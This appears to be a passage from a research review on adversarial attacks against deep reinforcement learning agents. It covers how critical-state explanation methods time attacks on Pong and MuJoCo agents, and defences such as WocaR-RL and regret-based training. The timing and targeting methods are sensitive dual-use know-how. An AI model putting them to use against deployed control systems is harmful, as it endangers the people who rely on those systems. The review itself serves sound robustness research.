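*A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025) ranks attacks by time step and by the part of the observation the attacker alters. The tests use CyberStrike, a strategy game built for the purpose. Ranking by both is useful because a decisive step may be vulnerable only through one particular input.

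Grushin and colleagues provide the most systematic measurements, though they used random actions instead of perturbed observations. In Pong and Beamrider, their scores, based on Q-values or log-probabilities, were very low at most time steps. High scores were so rare that half of the sample had to come from a procedure that sought out values not yet covered. This supports the idea that few moments are decisive, but only according to the agents' own estimates.

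They also calculated a safety margin for each step: the number of consecutive random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance, with about 95% confidence. For a tolerance of one unit of discounted reward in Beamrider, the results were:

| Agent | Average margin over all steps | Margin one step before the agent's death |
|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 4.7 actions | 2.0 actions |
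| A3C | 9.2 actions | 2.5 actions |

An agent can typically tolerate several random actions, but only about two in the moments before a death. These margins are looked up in a table based on the score rather than measured at each step, and the 95% requirement makes them conservative.

How concentrated the damage is also depends on how long the interference lasts. In Beamrider, 16 random actions in a row usually reduced the A3C agent's reward even at low scores, where a single random action had very little effect. An attacker who can control 16 consecutive steps has many more starting points to choose from than one limited to a single step, who has to find a rare moment.

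Random actions are also a weak test. In Pong, one in three has the same effect as the victim's own choice. Grushin and colleagues avoided forcing the action the policy ranks worst, because that ranking may be wrong. Testing every action would remove the need for the ranking at single steps, but the number of combinations grows quickly for longer runs.

The sampling left out the last 32 steps of every episode, which in Beamrider include the moments just before the final death. The measurements also took about a week on one machine for two games and two algorithms, even with an emulator that can save and restore states. The same test would be much harder on a physical robot.

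*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) offers indirect evidence. It identifies critical states by how much Q-values vary across actions, and links the discovery of a few especially critical ones to sudden progress in learning. A state that helps an agent learn quickly is a plausible target for an attacker, but learning speed doesn't measure how much a single error would hurt a trained agent's performance.

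### How the network's sensitivity changes over time

None of these measurements shows when the network is easiest to fool. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in four Atari games. For each state, Korkmaz computed the gradient of

J = −log π(a*),

where a* is the action the victim prefers on the unaltered image. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change lowers that action's probability fastest, and its length shows how fast.

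To find out whether the same direction works at many steps, Korkmaz combined the gradients gᵢ from the n states in a set S into the matrix

L(S) = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

The eigenvector u of L(S) with the largest eigenvalue is the single direction that best matches all the gradients for the set of states S. If u′ is the corresponding direction for another set of states, the ratio u′ᵀL(S)u′ / uᵀL(S)u measures how well u′ works on S compared with u. It ranges from 0 to 1.

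In runs without attacks, a fixed direction taken from earlier games captured 99% as much squared sensitivity as the best fixed direction for a new game in Freeway, 84% in BankHeist, 77% in RoadRunner and 49% in Pong. An attacker could probably prepare one perturbation for Freeway and use it at many moments. Computing each perturbation afresh has more benefit in Pong, because a reused direction captures only about half as much squared sensitivity.

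When Korkmaz applied Carlini-Wagner perturbations, the ratio stayed at 0.95 in Freeway but fell to 0.04 in Pong. So the directions that matter during an attack can differ greatly from those that matter in clean play. The experiment doesn't show how quickly they change after a single strike.

The length of the gradient, which reflects an agent's sensitivity, also varied over time. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it had larger jumps in agents trained to resist adversarial perturbations than in ordinary agents. An attacker who can choose when to strike could exploit these jumps. However, the plots use standardised values, so they show how unevenly each agent's sensitivity is spread over time, not which agent is more sensitive overall.

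This measure can peak at a poor moment to attack. With two actions, the gradient of J equals the probability of the less preferred action times a term for how fast the difference between the actions' scores changes. If that term is the same in two states, the gradient is 50 times larger where the victim is split 50–50 than where it is 99% certain. The measure therefore tends to be higher in undecided states, where a wrong action often reduces the return only slightly. Also measuring the return lost at each step would show how often the steps with large gradients are those where a wrong action does the most damage.

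### Separating a weak policy from an unforgiving task

A well-designed experiment would compare forced errors with perturbed observations at the same steps. The experimenter would save the state at each chosen step and rerun the rest of the episode once with no interference, once for each wrong action, and once for each attempt to induce that action with a perturbation of size ε. Random noise of the same size would serve as a control. If forced errors greatly reduce the return but perturbations rarely cause them, the choice of action matters in that state and the network is robust there. A state where perturbations often change the action but forced errors barely reduce the return is a poor target, even though the network is easily fooled there.

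This comparison would still leave open why an error is damaging. To find out, the experimenter could hand control to a stronger policy after the forced error and see whether it recovers. Grushin and colleagues considered measuring losses under optimal play, which would make the result depend only on the environment, but rejected the idea because finding a near-optimal policy can be too difficult. A policy that is better than the victim's but not optimal is enough for a one-sided test. If it recovers, the victim could have too, but if it fails, either recovery is impossible or the policy may not be good enough.

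Suppose the victim's expected return is 20 in some state and 12 after a forced error, while the stronger policy's is 21 and 19. The error lowers the victim's expected return by 8 and the stronger policy's by 2, so at least 6 of the 8 come from the victim's poor recovery. If perturbations induce the error in 30% of attempts, each attempt lowers the victim's return by 2.4 on average. Making the network harder to fool, so that only 10% of attempts succeed, would reduce this loss to 0.8. Teaching the victim to recover as well as the stronger policy would reduce it to 0.6, even if the network remained just as easy to fool.

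## Methods that find decisive states to explain an agent, and their use in attacks

Measuring how much harm an error would do at every step takes a lot of simulation. Users and developers, as well as attackers, want to know which steps matter. A user deciding whether to trust an agent can't watch every episode, and a developer whose agent keeps losing wants to know where the losses begin and where more training would help. A short list of the moments that decided an episode would help both. Researchers who build such lists usually call decisive states "critical states" or "important time steps".

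Earlier explanations mostly dealt with single actions, for instance by marking the part of the image that led an agent to move left. Guo, Wu and colleagues (*EDGE*, 2021) note that this doesn't explain why the agent won or lost. Amir and Amir (*HIGHLIGHTS*, 2018) made short video summaries of an agent's play from the states with the largest value gap, the measure Torrey and Taylor had used for teaching. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, 2018) showed people states where the best action had a much higher Q-value than the average action, or where the action distribution had low entropy. Seeing how the agent acts in these states helps people judge when to rely on it.

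These measures use the agent's own value estimates or probabilities, so they can mislead in the same ways as the timing scores. Three later methods use the results of episodes to learn which steps matter.

### EDGE: predicting the result from the steps

EDGE needs recorded episodes with their states, actions and final results, but not the agent's network. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, converts each step into a list of numbers h and the whole episode into another list e. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then turns each step t into a single number fₜ. It measures the similarity of two steps as

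a² · k₁(h, h′) + b² · k₂(e, e′),

where k₁ and k₂ equal 1 for identical inputs and fall towards 0 as the inputs differ. The first term compares the steps themselves, and the second compares the episodes they belong to. The model predicts the result y from a weighted sum,

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T,

and the weights serve as the importance of each step. For games that end in a win or a loss, a softmax converts such sums into probabilities.

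In the main version of EDGE, the weights are the same for every episode, so it ranks time steps, such as step 60, instead of states. To explain a particular episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate most strongly with the top-ranked ones.

According to the supplement to *EDGE*, the model trained on 21,500 episodes of Pong and predicted the result of unseen ones with 99.9% accuracy. The episodes have at most 200 steps and a reward only at the end, so each one appears to be a single rally. In a lost rally, the top-ranked steps were the last few, when the agent missed the ball. Such steps can predict the result without affecting it, because once the ball is behind the paddle, no action can save the point.

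### StateMask: finding where random actions do no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, changed the agent's actions instead of only watching them. They trained a second policy, the mask, that outputs 0 or 1 in each state. If it outputs 0, the agent acts normally. If it outputs 1, a random action replaces the agent's choice. The mask should randomise many actions while keeping the expected return close to the original, so training minimises

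|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the expected return. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask outputs 0 there.

The absolute value makes this hard to optimise, because a method that simply raises the masked return when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high could go back and forth forever. Cheng and colleagues instead raise the masked return under a ceiling of 2η(original) − η(masked, before the update). If the original return is 10 and the masked return is 7, the ceiling is 13, and any new masked return between 7 and 13 is no further from 10 than the old one.

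The mask closely resembles the antagonist of Yu and colleagues but has the reverse goal, since it receives a bonus for each random action instead of a penalty for each strike.

The bonus matters because a mask that never randomises anything also preserves the return. Cheng and colleagues set the bonus to zero in five of the ten test environments, so their objective did not rule out such a mask there. The rankings in those five may depend on how quickly training stopped randomising each state. Across all ten, the return with the mask differed from the original by 5.2% on average and 15% at most.

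They also acknowledge that effects can cancel out. If a random action lowers the return by 1 in one state and raises it by 1 in another, the mask can randomise both, and neither state looks important. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the method to groups of agents that share information about masked states. It lists heavy computation and limited exploration among StateMask's weaknesses.

### The Deep State Identifier: learning from videos

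Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, need even less information than EDGE. Their Deep State Identifier learns from videos labelled with returns and never sees the agent's actions. One network, the predictor G, estimates the return from the frames. A second network, the detector, gives each frame t a score mₜ between 0 and 1. Training the detector minimises

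error of G on frames weighted by mₜ + 0.005 · Σ mₜ − 2 · error of G on frames weighted by 1 − mₜ.

The first term requires the selected frames to be enough to predict the return. The second keeps the selection small. The third rewards the detector when the remaining frames are useless for prediction, which discourages it from leaving out important ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector in a grid world where the agent must find a key, open a locked door and reach a ball. They labelled the states around opening doors and picking up the key as critical. The F1 score, which is lowered by both missed states and false alarms, was 80% with all three terms and 69% with the first term alone. The detector also scored opening a door higher with the key (81 out of 100) than without it (67), so its scores depended partly on what had happened earlier.

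The detector processes each episode forwards and backwards, so a frame's score can depend on later frames. This is fine for explaining a finished episode, but an attacker in a live game doesn't have those frames. StateMask scores the current state alone, which makes it easier to use during play. Using EDGE's ranking takes even less information, because the attacker only has to count steps.

### Testing the explanations by attack

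The truly decisive states in a game like Pong are unknown, so researchers test explanations by changing the agent's actions at the steps ranked most important. Guo and colleagues explained 2,000 winning episodes and chose the 30 step numbers that ranked highest across them. They then forced the agent to take random actions at those steps in 500 new episodes and measured the change in its win rate. Liu and colleagues followed the same protocol. Cheng and colleagues instead randomised the agent's actions at the top 10% of steps.

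The changes in Pong, in percentage points, were:

| Experiment | How the steps were chosen | Steps | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | EDGE | 30 | −65.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Four older methods | 30 | −19.9 to −30.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Deep State Identifier, one policy | 30 | −77.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Deep State Identifier, several policies | 30 | −85.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Random | 30 | −54.9 |
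| Cheng and colleagues | StateMask | 10% | −84.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | EDGE | 10% | −63.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Best Q-value minus average Q-value | 10% | −36.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Highest V(s) | 10% | −0.4 |

Liu and colleagues print the random baseline's 54.9-point change in win rate without a minus sign, but it must be a fall, because a win rate high enough to drop by 85.9 points can't rise by 54.9. Random timing therefore accounts for most of the damage that EDGE causes with 30 steps. If the two experiments are comparable, the four older methods did less damage than random timing. Both experiments used an agent from the same public source, but only Liu and colleagues ran the random baseline.

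Random timing works so well because 30 steps is at least 15% of a rally of up to 200 steps, so some of the random actions will probably occur when the ball is close. A poor ranking can do worse by selecting mostly steps where the agent's action doesn't matter, or step numbers that many rallies never reach.

EDGE looks better with a smaller budget. The supplement to *EDGE* reports that randomising ten steps lowered the win rate by 61.9 points, a larger drop than Liu and colleagues got from 30 random steps. The older methods lowered it by between 4.3 and 13.2 points with ten steps. A fixed list of ten step numbers can work only if the agent's rallies are much the same each time. Random starting positions or sticky actions would probably make such a list less useful.

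The results are weaker in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a MuJoCo game in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. Attacking the 30 steps chosen by EDGE lowered the runner's win rate by 35.1 points, compared with 29.3 to 33.9 points for the four older methods. Over three runs, only the difference between EDGE and Rationale Net, one of the four, had a p-value below 0.05. The Deep State Identifier lowered the win rate by 45.1 points.

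When Cheng and colleagues ran EDGE on that game, it lowered the win rate by only 2.6 points, compared with 35.9 for StateMask. Part of the difference from the original figure comes from the smaller budget. But Guo and colleagues had measured a fall of 9.6 points with 10 steps and 29.3 points with 20 steps, which is 10% of a 200-step episode. This disagreement suggests that the results depend heavily on implementation details, and it makes StateMask's advantage in this game hard to trust.

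We can't conclude much about *HIGHLIGHTS* or the critical-state work of Huang, Bhatia and colleagues from the poor result for V(s). Cheng and colleagues attribute V(s) to both, but both use measures that compare actions, while V(s) only shows how well the agent is doing. The best Q-value minus the average, which Cheng and colleagues took from the LazyMDP method, is much closer to those measures, and attacks timed with it did far more damage in Pong.

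### From one policy to another

Liu and colleagues also attacked Pong agents that the detector had never seen. The changes in win rate were:

| Victim | Random steps | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy seen in training | −54.9 | −77.7 | −85.9 |
| New random seed | −63.3 | −30.7 | −85.5 |
| Different amount of training | −50.2 | −30.6 | −83.7 |
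| Different network size | −49.9 | −39.6 | −76.5 |

Attacks timed by a detector trained on one policy did much less damage than randomly timed attacks when the victim was a different policy. The detector had apparently learned when the first policy's rallies were decided, and another agent's difficult moments come at different times. Training the detector on episodes from several policies solved most of the problem.

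Some critical states in Pong are decisive for almost any player, such as those in which the ball is about to reach the paddle, while others matter only because of how one agent plays. The detector trained on several policies seems to have found more of the first kind, which makes it more useful against unfamiliar victims but possibly less useful for explaining what is unusual about one of them.

### Is the test circular?

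The test is partly circular for StateMask. Its training finds states in which random actions do little harm, and the test then applies random actions in the remaining states. StateMask therefore optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, while the competing methods learn to predict results or estimate values. A large fall in win rate shows that the training worked and that the ranking carries over to new episodes, but not that harm from a random action is the best definition of importance for someone trying to understand the agent.

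The test is more informative for EDGE and the Deep State Identifier, which learn from recordings without interfering in any episode. If attacking the steps they use to predict the result lowers the agent's performance much more than attacking random steps, this shows that those steps also influence the result.

Guo and colleagues introduced a second test that rewards short explanations. It takes the longest unbroken run among the top-ranked steps, replays the episode up to that point, applies random actions during the run and lets the agent finish. With the sign that Cheng and colleagues use, the fidelity score is

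log(|d|/d_max) − log(l/L),

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. Suppose randomising 5 of 200 steps causes half the maximum change. The score is log 20, or about 3.0. Randomising 20 steps to cause 80% of the maximum change scores only log 8, or about 2.1. The absolute value also gives credit for a random action that rescues the agent, which is reasonable for an explanation but not for an attack. And a single decisive step can drop out altogether if the longest run is elsewhere.

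Cheng and colleagues avoided this circularity with a user study. They showed 41 people videos with steps highlighted by four methods and asked which highlighting best matched their intuition. For a near-optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker agent 59% did. But an explanation that matches a viewer's idea of football may not be a good guide to what the agent will do next. Asking participants to predict the agent's mistakes would have tested that more directly.

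### Changed actions and changed observations

All of these tests replace the agent's action, so they measure how decisive a state is but not whether it is fragile. A ranking that does very well on them could therefore be a poor guide to when to perturb observations.

Tests with random actions can also underestimate the danger of an attack. In the critical point attack, two deliberately chosen wrong actions were enough to make a Pong agent miss the ball, while these tests used 30 random ones.

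The supplement to *EDGE* suggests altering observations only at the steps an explanation identifies, but leaves this to future work. A useful experiment would apply the same perturbation method, with equal budgets, to steps chosen in four ways: by StateMask's ranking, by the preference score, by a learned antagonist and at random. Recording how often each perturbation changed the action would make it easy to recognise a ranking that selected decisive states where the agent's action is hard to change.

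### What an explanation gives an attacker

The papers on EDGE (Guo and colleagues) and StateMask (Cheng and colleagues) both present attacks as a use of their explanations, but the methods would save an attacker different amounts of work. EDGE produces a list of step numbers that anyone can follow without observing the game, though the list may stop working if the agent or its starting positions change. A trained StateMask network can score states during play, and an attacker who was given one could skip the training, which took up to 80 million steps in the strategy game StarCraft II.

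None of their experiments compares an attacker who has a published explanation with one who doesn't. The transfer results for the Deep State Identifier suggest that keeping explanations secret would offer limited protection. An attacker could train several agents on the same game, record them and learn which states are decisive without seeing the victim's explanation. The attacker would still need a way to make the victim err in those states.

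### An attack through another player's behaviour

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses critical states to train an attacker, ARCS, which is another player or vehicle in the victim's environment. During the final attack, ARCS behaves in unusual ways that lead the victim to make mistakes, without falsifying the victim's observations or overriding its actions.

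The language model designs the attacker's reward. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote four candidate reward functions and the attacker trained briefly with each. GPT-4o then picked the most successful candidate and used the results to write the next four. For a sumo match between humanoids, the final function rewarded the attacker for standing upright, approaching the opponent, unbalancing it and pushing it out of the ring.

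Jiang and colleagues then trained a selector to find between 20 and 40 states per episode where replacing the victim's action with a random one would lower its return the most. This is close to StateMask with the goal reversed. In those states, the attacker received an extra reward of

ΔA − ΔO,

where ΔA is meant to measure the change in the victim's next action and ΔO the change in its next observation. The idea is to find states where a small change in what the victim sees causes a large change in what it does. That would combine decisiveness with a form of fragility, which the explanation methods don't measure.

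The published formulas may not achieve this. They compare a model's prediction of the victim's next observation and action with what happened after the attacker moved. If the model is accurate and the attacker's policy hasn't changed, both differences should be close to zero apart from randomness. The reward may therefore reflect errors in the model more than the victim's sensitivity.

The attack's success rates, averaged over three MuJoCo games and three highway tasks, were:

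| Attacker's basic reward | Before critical-state training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 41% | 46% |
| Attacker's reward minus victim's reward | 53% | 59% |
| Written by the language model | 64% | 68% |

The choice of reward mattered more than the critical states. Critical-state training added 3 to 8 percentage points in each environment, but it also gave the attacker more training. A control with the same amount of extra training, or with randomly chosen states, would show how much of the improvement came from selecting critical states.

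A separate test of the selector is more convincing. With no interference, the victims failed in 48% of episodes on average. Random actions in randomly chosen states raised this to 52%, while random actions in the same number of states chosen by the selector raised it to 77%. Random timing did little damage in these environments, unlike in Pong, so the selector found states where errors matter more. The test is still circular in the same way as StateMask's, because the selector learned from the same kind of interference.

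Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can't modify the victim's actions or see inside its network. But training the selector requires replacing the victim's actions and measuring its return. An attacker would need to do this beforehand in a simulator with a copy of the victim, even if the final attack only requires playing against the victim.

### Using decisive states to improve the agent

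Developers can use the same rankings to correct mistakes. Guo and colleagues replayed lost episodes up to ten times each, tried random actions at five consecutive critical steps and stored the ones that led to a win. The agent then used the stored actions whenever it met a similar state. This raised the win rate by 2.8 points in Pong and 2.9 in You-Shall-Not-Pass. More replays per episode didn't always help, because an action that wins one episode can cause a loss in another.

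They had more success against an opponent in You-Shall-Not-Pass that won by falling over in ways that confused the runner. Hiding the opponent from the runner at the steps EDGE identified raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 points for the four older methods. This worked because the distracting behaviour appeared in one identifiable part of the runner's observation.

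*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) retrains the agent from its critical states. With probability p, the training program runs the current agent, finds the most critical state in the episode and starts a new episode there. Otherwise it starts from the usual initial state. The agent trains with PPO and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that it doesn't just repeat what it already does.

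They also simplified StateMask. If a random action is never better on average than the agent's own choice, randomising actions can't raise the expected return. This follows from the identity that adds up one-step losses in expected return, since each replaced action then has a loss of zero or more. The objective therefore no longer needs the absolute value, and the mask can be trained to maximise the return plus a bonus for each randomised step. Training took 16.8% less time, and the explanations scored about as well.

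The assumption is doubtful for the agents that need RICE most, because an agent that makes systematic mistakes may do better with a random action in some states. *StateMask* had already compared its method with directly maximising the masked return and found that the direct version gave less faithful explanations for poorly trained agents.

RICE nevertheless improved performance in all eight main environments. The following results include a version that starts from random visited states instead of critical ones:

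| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Starting only from critical states | RICE with random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Evading malware detection | 42.2% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

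The comparison with random states is the fairest, because both versions use the same mixture of starting points and the same exploration bonus. Critical states gave a clear advantage in driving and network defence but hardly any in Hopper. Training only from critical states made the driving and network-defence agents worse than before, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting, since the agent sees too narrow a range of situations. Values of p between 0.25 and 0.5 worked best.

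RICE needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state and an agent that already reaches most of the useful states. It also spends some training on decisive states where the agent already takes the best action, so restarting there brings little improvement. These states are especially good targets for an attacker, because making the agent take a different action there can do the most harm.

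## Training and certifying policies against well-timed perturbations

A guarantee against attacks that may perturb every step also covers timed attacks with the same limit on perturbation size, because an attacker who may perturb every step may also leave any step alone. For example, if no attack that may perturb every step by up to ε can push a policy's expected return below 15, then no attack that perturbs only two steps by up to ε can do so either. A developer can therefore protect an agent from timed attacks without knowing which steps are decisive.

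The argument holds only if the policy is guaranteed to withstand the strongest attack, whereas a test measures robustness against one particular attack. In the decision tree of Yu and colleagues, perturbing every step did far less damage than perturbing two well-chosen ones, so surviving a weak uniform attack is little evidence that a policy will survive a well-timed one. The argument also assumes the same ε for both attacks, but an attacker who perturbs only a few steps may risk larger changes, such as the single pixel of any brightness that Qu and colleagues used in Breakout.

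Guarding against every attack schedule can also lower return. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, describe a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. Suppose the narrow bridge is worth 10 and the wide one 8. An attacker who perturbs every step makes the traveller fall off the narrow bridge, which reduces the return to 0, while an attacker who perturbs a single step reduces it only to 9. If neither attack does any harm on the wide bridge, the traveller should take the wide bridge against the first attacker but would earn 1 more on the narrow bridge against the second.

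Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023) report in *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that CARRL, which picks actions by their worst-case value, performs worse than an ordinary DQN agent when neither is attacked. CARRL scored 13.0 in Pong and 18.5 in the road-crossing game Freeway, compared with 21.0 and 33.9 for DQN. Another robust method, RADIAL, scored 21.0 and 33.2, so this loss of performance isn't inevitable.

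### Perturbing a fraction of the training steps

An early defence was to train the agent on perturbed observations. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until they played well, then continued training while perturbing each observation with probability p. They used FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.004, about one intensity level in an 8-bit image.

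The agents' returns fell and then recovered at p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, but didn't recover during the experiment at p = 0.8 and p = 1. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once there are enough perturbed steps in the memory that DQN samples from for training. The recovered agents played almost as well as the original agent when there was no attack, and better than it when FGSM perturbed every step.

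Behzadan and Munir didn't test a timed attack, and random perturbations are a poor substitute for timed ones in training. Suppose an episode has ten states, and a wrong action lowers the return by 8 in one of them and has no effect in the others. If every perturbation causes a wrong action, perturbing each state with probability 0.1 averages one perturbation per episode and lowers the return by 0.8 on average. A timed attacker who makes one perturbation per episode lowers it by 8, because the attacker can choose the state that matters.

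The same objection applies to one of the two training attackers that Nakanishi and colleagues propose. With a fixed probability, this attacker uses the perturbation that looks worst for the agent, and otherwise it adds random noise within the limit. Because the probability is the same in every state, the attacker does not concentrate these worst-looking perturbations on the decisive states.

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) compares three schedules for training PPO agents on three Atari games. The first starts without perturbations and then perturbs every observation, the second gradually raises the share of perturbed observations to half, and the third, Wang's own method, perturbs every observation from the start. Wang reports that the third produced the most robust agents.

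The reason may be which policy played the training games, rather than the share of perturbed steps. In the method with a rising share, the unperturbed policy played and the perturbations only altered the recorded observations, so the agent got no practice in the situations that follow a successful attack. In Wang's method, the perturbed policy played, so the agent had to cope with the errors the perturbations caused.

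### Stabilising the agent's actions

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* takes a different approach.

 
This 2020 paper adds a penalty to the training loss that discourages the agent from changing its action when its observation changes slightly:

max over s̃ within ε of s of D(π(· | s), π(· | s̃))

D measures how much two action distributions differ. The paper proves that a small difference limits how much an attacker can reduce the agent's return. RADIAL takes a similar approach, minimising an upper bound on the agent's training loss under perturbation.

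Such methods make policies less fragile, but the basic penalty gives critical and unimportant states the same weight. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two policies that both reach home safely, one by a route close to a bomb. Even if both policies are equally stable, one small deviation can kill the agent on the route near the bomb.

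### Training against a learned attacker

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training an attacker. The attacker sees the true state, outputs a perturbed one and receives the negative of the agent's reward. It can also output the true state unchanged, so in principle it can learn to attack on any schedule. A later version, PA-ATLA, makes the attacker's task easier. The attacker chooses a wrong action, and a targeted FGSM perturbation then tries to make the agent take it.

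In practice, the agent trains only against the attackers that the algorithm finds. Belaire and colleagues tested a PA-ATLA agent under random perturbations of size 0.15. Its return fell from 3,449 to 1,564 in Hopper and from 6,289 to 3,414 in HalfCheetah. Their own PPO-based agent lost less than 2% in both tasks. An agent that fails under random noise has no general robustness guarantee that would also cover timed attacks.

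Learned attackers can also make a test too easy. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a weak one against another. They therefore tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

Their defence, Advis, needs no second agent. It takes episodes from ordinary training and estimates how likely each would be under attack, by multiplying the ratio

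(probability of the action under the worst perturbation) / (probability of the action when the agent took it)

over the steps. If perturbation cuts the probability of each good action from 0.9 to 0.6, a run of ten good actions becomes only 1.7% as likely as before. An attacker limited to two of the ten steps would leave it 44% as likely. Advis assumes the first kind of attacker, so it may be much too pessimistic about rare attacks.

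### Extra protection for decisive states

Liang and colleagues have tried weighting protection towards decisive states. Their method, WocaR-RL, first estimates the return that would remain if an attacker perturbed every later step:

Q_worst(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[min over a′ in F(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)]

As before, F(s′) is the set of actions a perturbation can induce in the next state s′. The method finds it by computing bounds on the network's output over all allowed perturbations. It then multiplies the penalty on action changes in each state by

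w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q_worst(s, a).

This weight resembles the largest drop in return that one step can cause, and the penalty measures fragility, so their product is largest in states that are both decisive and fragile. The agent also learns to prefer actions with a high Q_worst, which should steer it away from the bomb. In Walker2d, WocaR-RL earned 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training samples. The whole method contributed to this result, not just the weights.

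The weights can fail to distinguish decisive states from others if later attacks are too powerful. Suppose V is 10 in two states and an attacker who perturbs all later steps can always reduce the return to 0. Both states then have a weight of 10, even if the agent's next action matters in only one of them. Calculating Q_worst for an attacker with a few perturbations left would distinguish the states better, but the network would need the remaining budget as an input.

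### Robust agents under timed attacks

Belaire and colleagues tested several defences against both the preference-score attack of Lin and colleagues and the critical point attack. Their own methods try to make errors less costly. For an observation z and a set N(z) of nearby states that could be the true one, they define the regret of a policy that takes action a as

δ(z) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ E[δ(z′)].

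The difference between the first two terms is the immediate reward the agent could lose by mistaking the true state for z. An agent that minimises the total avoids situations where such mistakes would lose it a lot of reward, for example by leaving more room around other cars. RAD-DRN does this with a DQN-style network and RAD-PPO with PPO, while RAD-CHT trains against a series of increasingly capable attackers.

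The following scores are for driving on a simulated highway. The learned attacker could strike at every second step, and the last two columns describe the preference-score attack:

| Agent | No attack | Learned attacker | Preference-score attack | Attempts | Attempts that changed the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 28.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6 | 5% |
| WocaR-RL | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6 | 12% |
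| RAD-DRN | 24.9 | 22.7 | 9.9 | 6 | 40% |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 7 | 10% |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 8 | 60% |

RADIAL's actions were the hardest to change, but it had the lowest score under the timed attack. RAD-CHT's action changed in 60% of attempts, yet its score fell very little. Limiting the harm from errors therefore seems to have helped more in this task than preventing them.

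The RADIAL score can't be an ordinary average, however. If the attempts are per episode, six attempts with a 5% success rate change 0.3 actions per episode on average, so at least 70% of episodes contain no changed action. Belaire and colleagues report a score of about 22 without an attack in this comparison, which would keep the average above 15 unless some scores were far below zero. They call the data an "example set", and it may consist mainly of episodes in which an attack succeeded. In that case, the scores measure how well each agent copes with an error rather than its expected return under attack.

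RAD-DRN's results show why testing against a frequent attack can't replace testing against a timed one. It lost 2.2 points to an attacker that could perturb half the steps, but 15 points to a timed attacker that made six attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because the learned attackers trained for only 10,000 frames and the two attacks may have used different kinds of perturbation.

In Pong, where the learned attacker could act every fifth step, the return fell from 21 to −20 for an ordinary PPO agent, 11.0 for RADIAL, 14.0 for RAD-DRN, 18.7 for WocaR-RL and 20.1 for RAD-PPO. Belaire and colleagues attribute RAD-DRN's weaker result to sparse rewards. The regret formula compares immediate rewards, and in Pong the reward comes only after the ball has passed the paddle, when the action no longer matters. They credit RAD-PPO's better result to PPO, but don't explain how RAD-PPO avoids this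 problem.

Belaire and colleagues report that their methods did better than the other defences against the critical point attack in all the domains they tested. Methods that mainly stabilise the agent's actions failed more often as attacks became stronger or more frequent, while CARRL kept some of its robustness.

### Weaker training attacks in critical states

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, weaken the training attack in critical states, which is nearly the opposite of what WocaR-RL does. In their example, an agent must cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker corrupts every observation on the bridge, the agent always falls and never learns to cross. In open terrain, the agent can recover from much larger perturbations and learn from them.

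They therefore limit the attack so that a share α of what it could destroy remains within reach:

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

Each Q is the value of the best policy under those conditions. If the normal value is 10, the worst-case value is 2 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn 6.8. α also affects how readily the agent takes a safer route. The agent switches roughly when the improvement in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the normal return it gives up. With α = 0.6, a detour that lowers the normal return by 2 is worthwhile if it improves the worst case by more than 3.

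A deep reinforcement learning agent can't compute these values exactly, so a separate network estimates the return for each state and perturbation size. The program tries 40 sizes and finds the largest that satisfies the condition. It then draws the perturbation size at random so that 99% of draws fall below this maximum. The average draw is about a fifth of the maximum.

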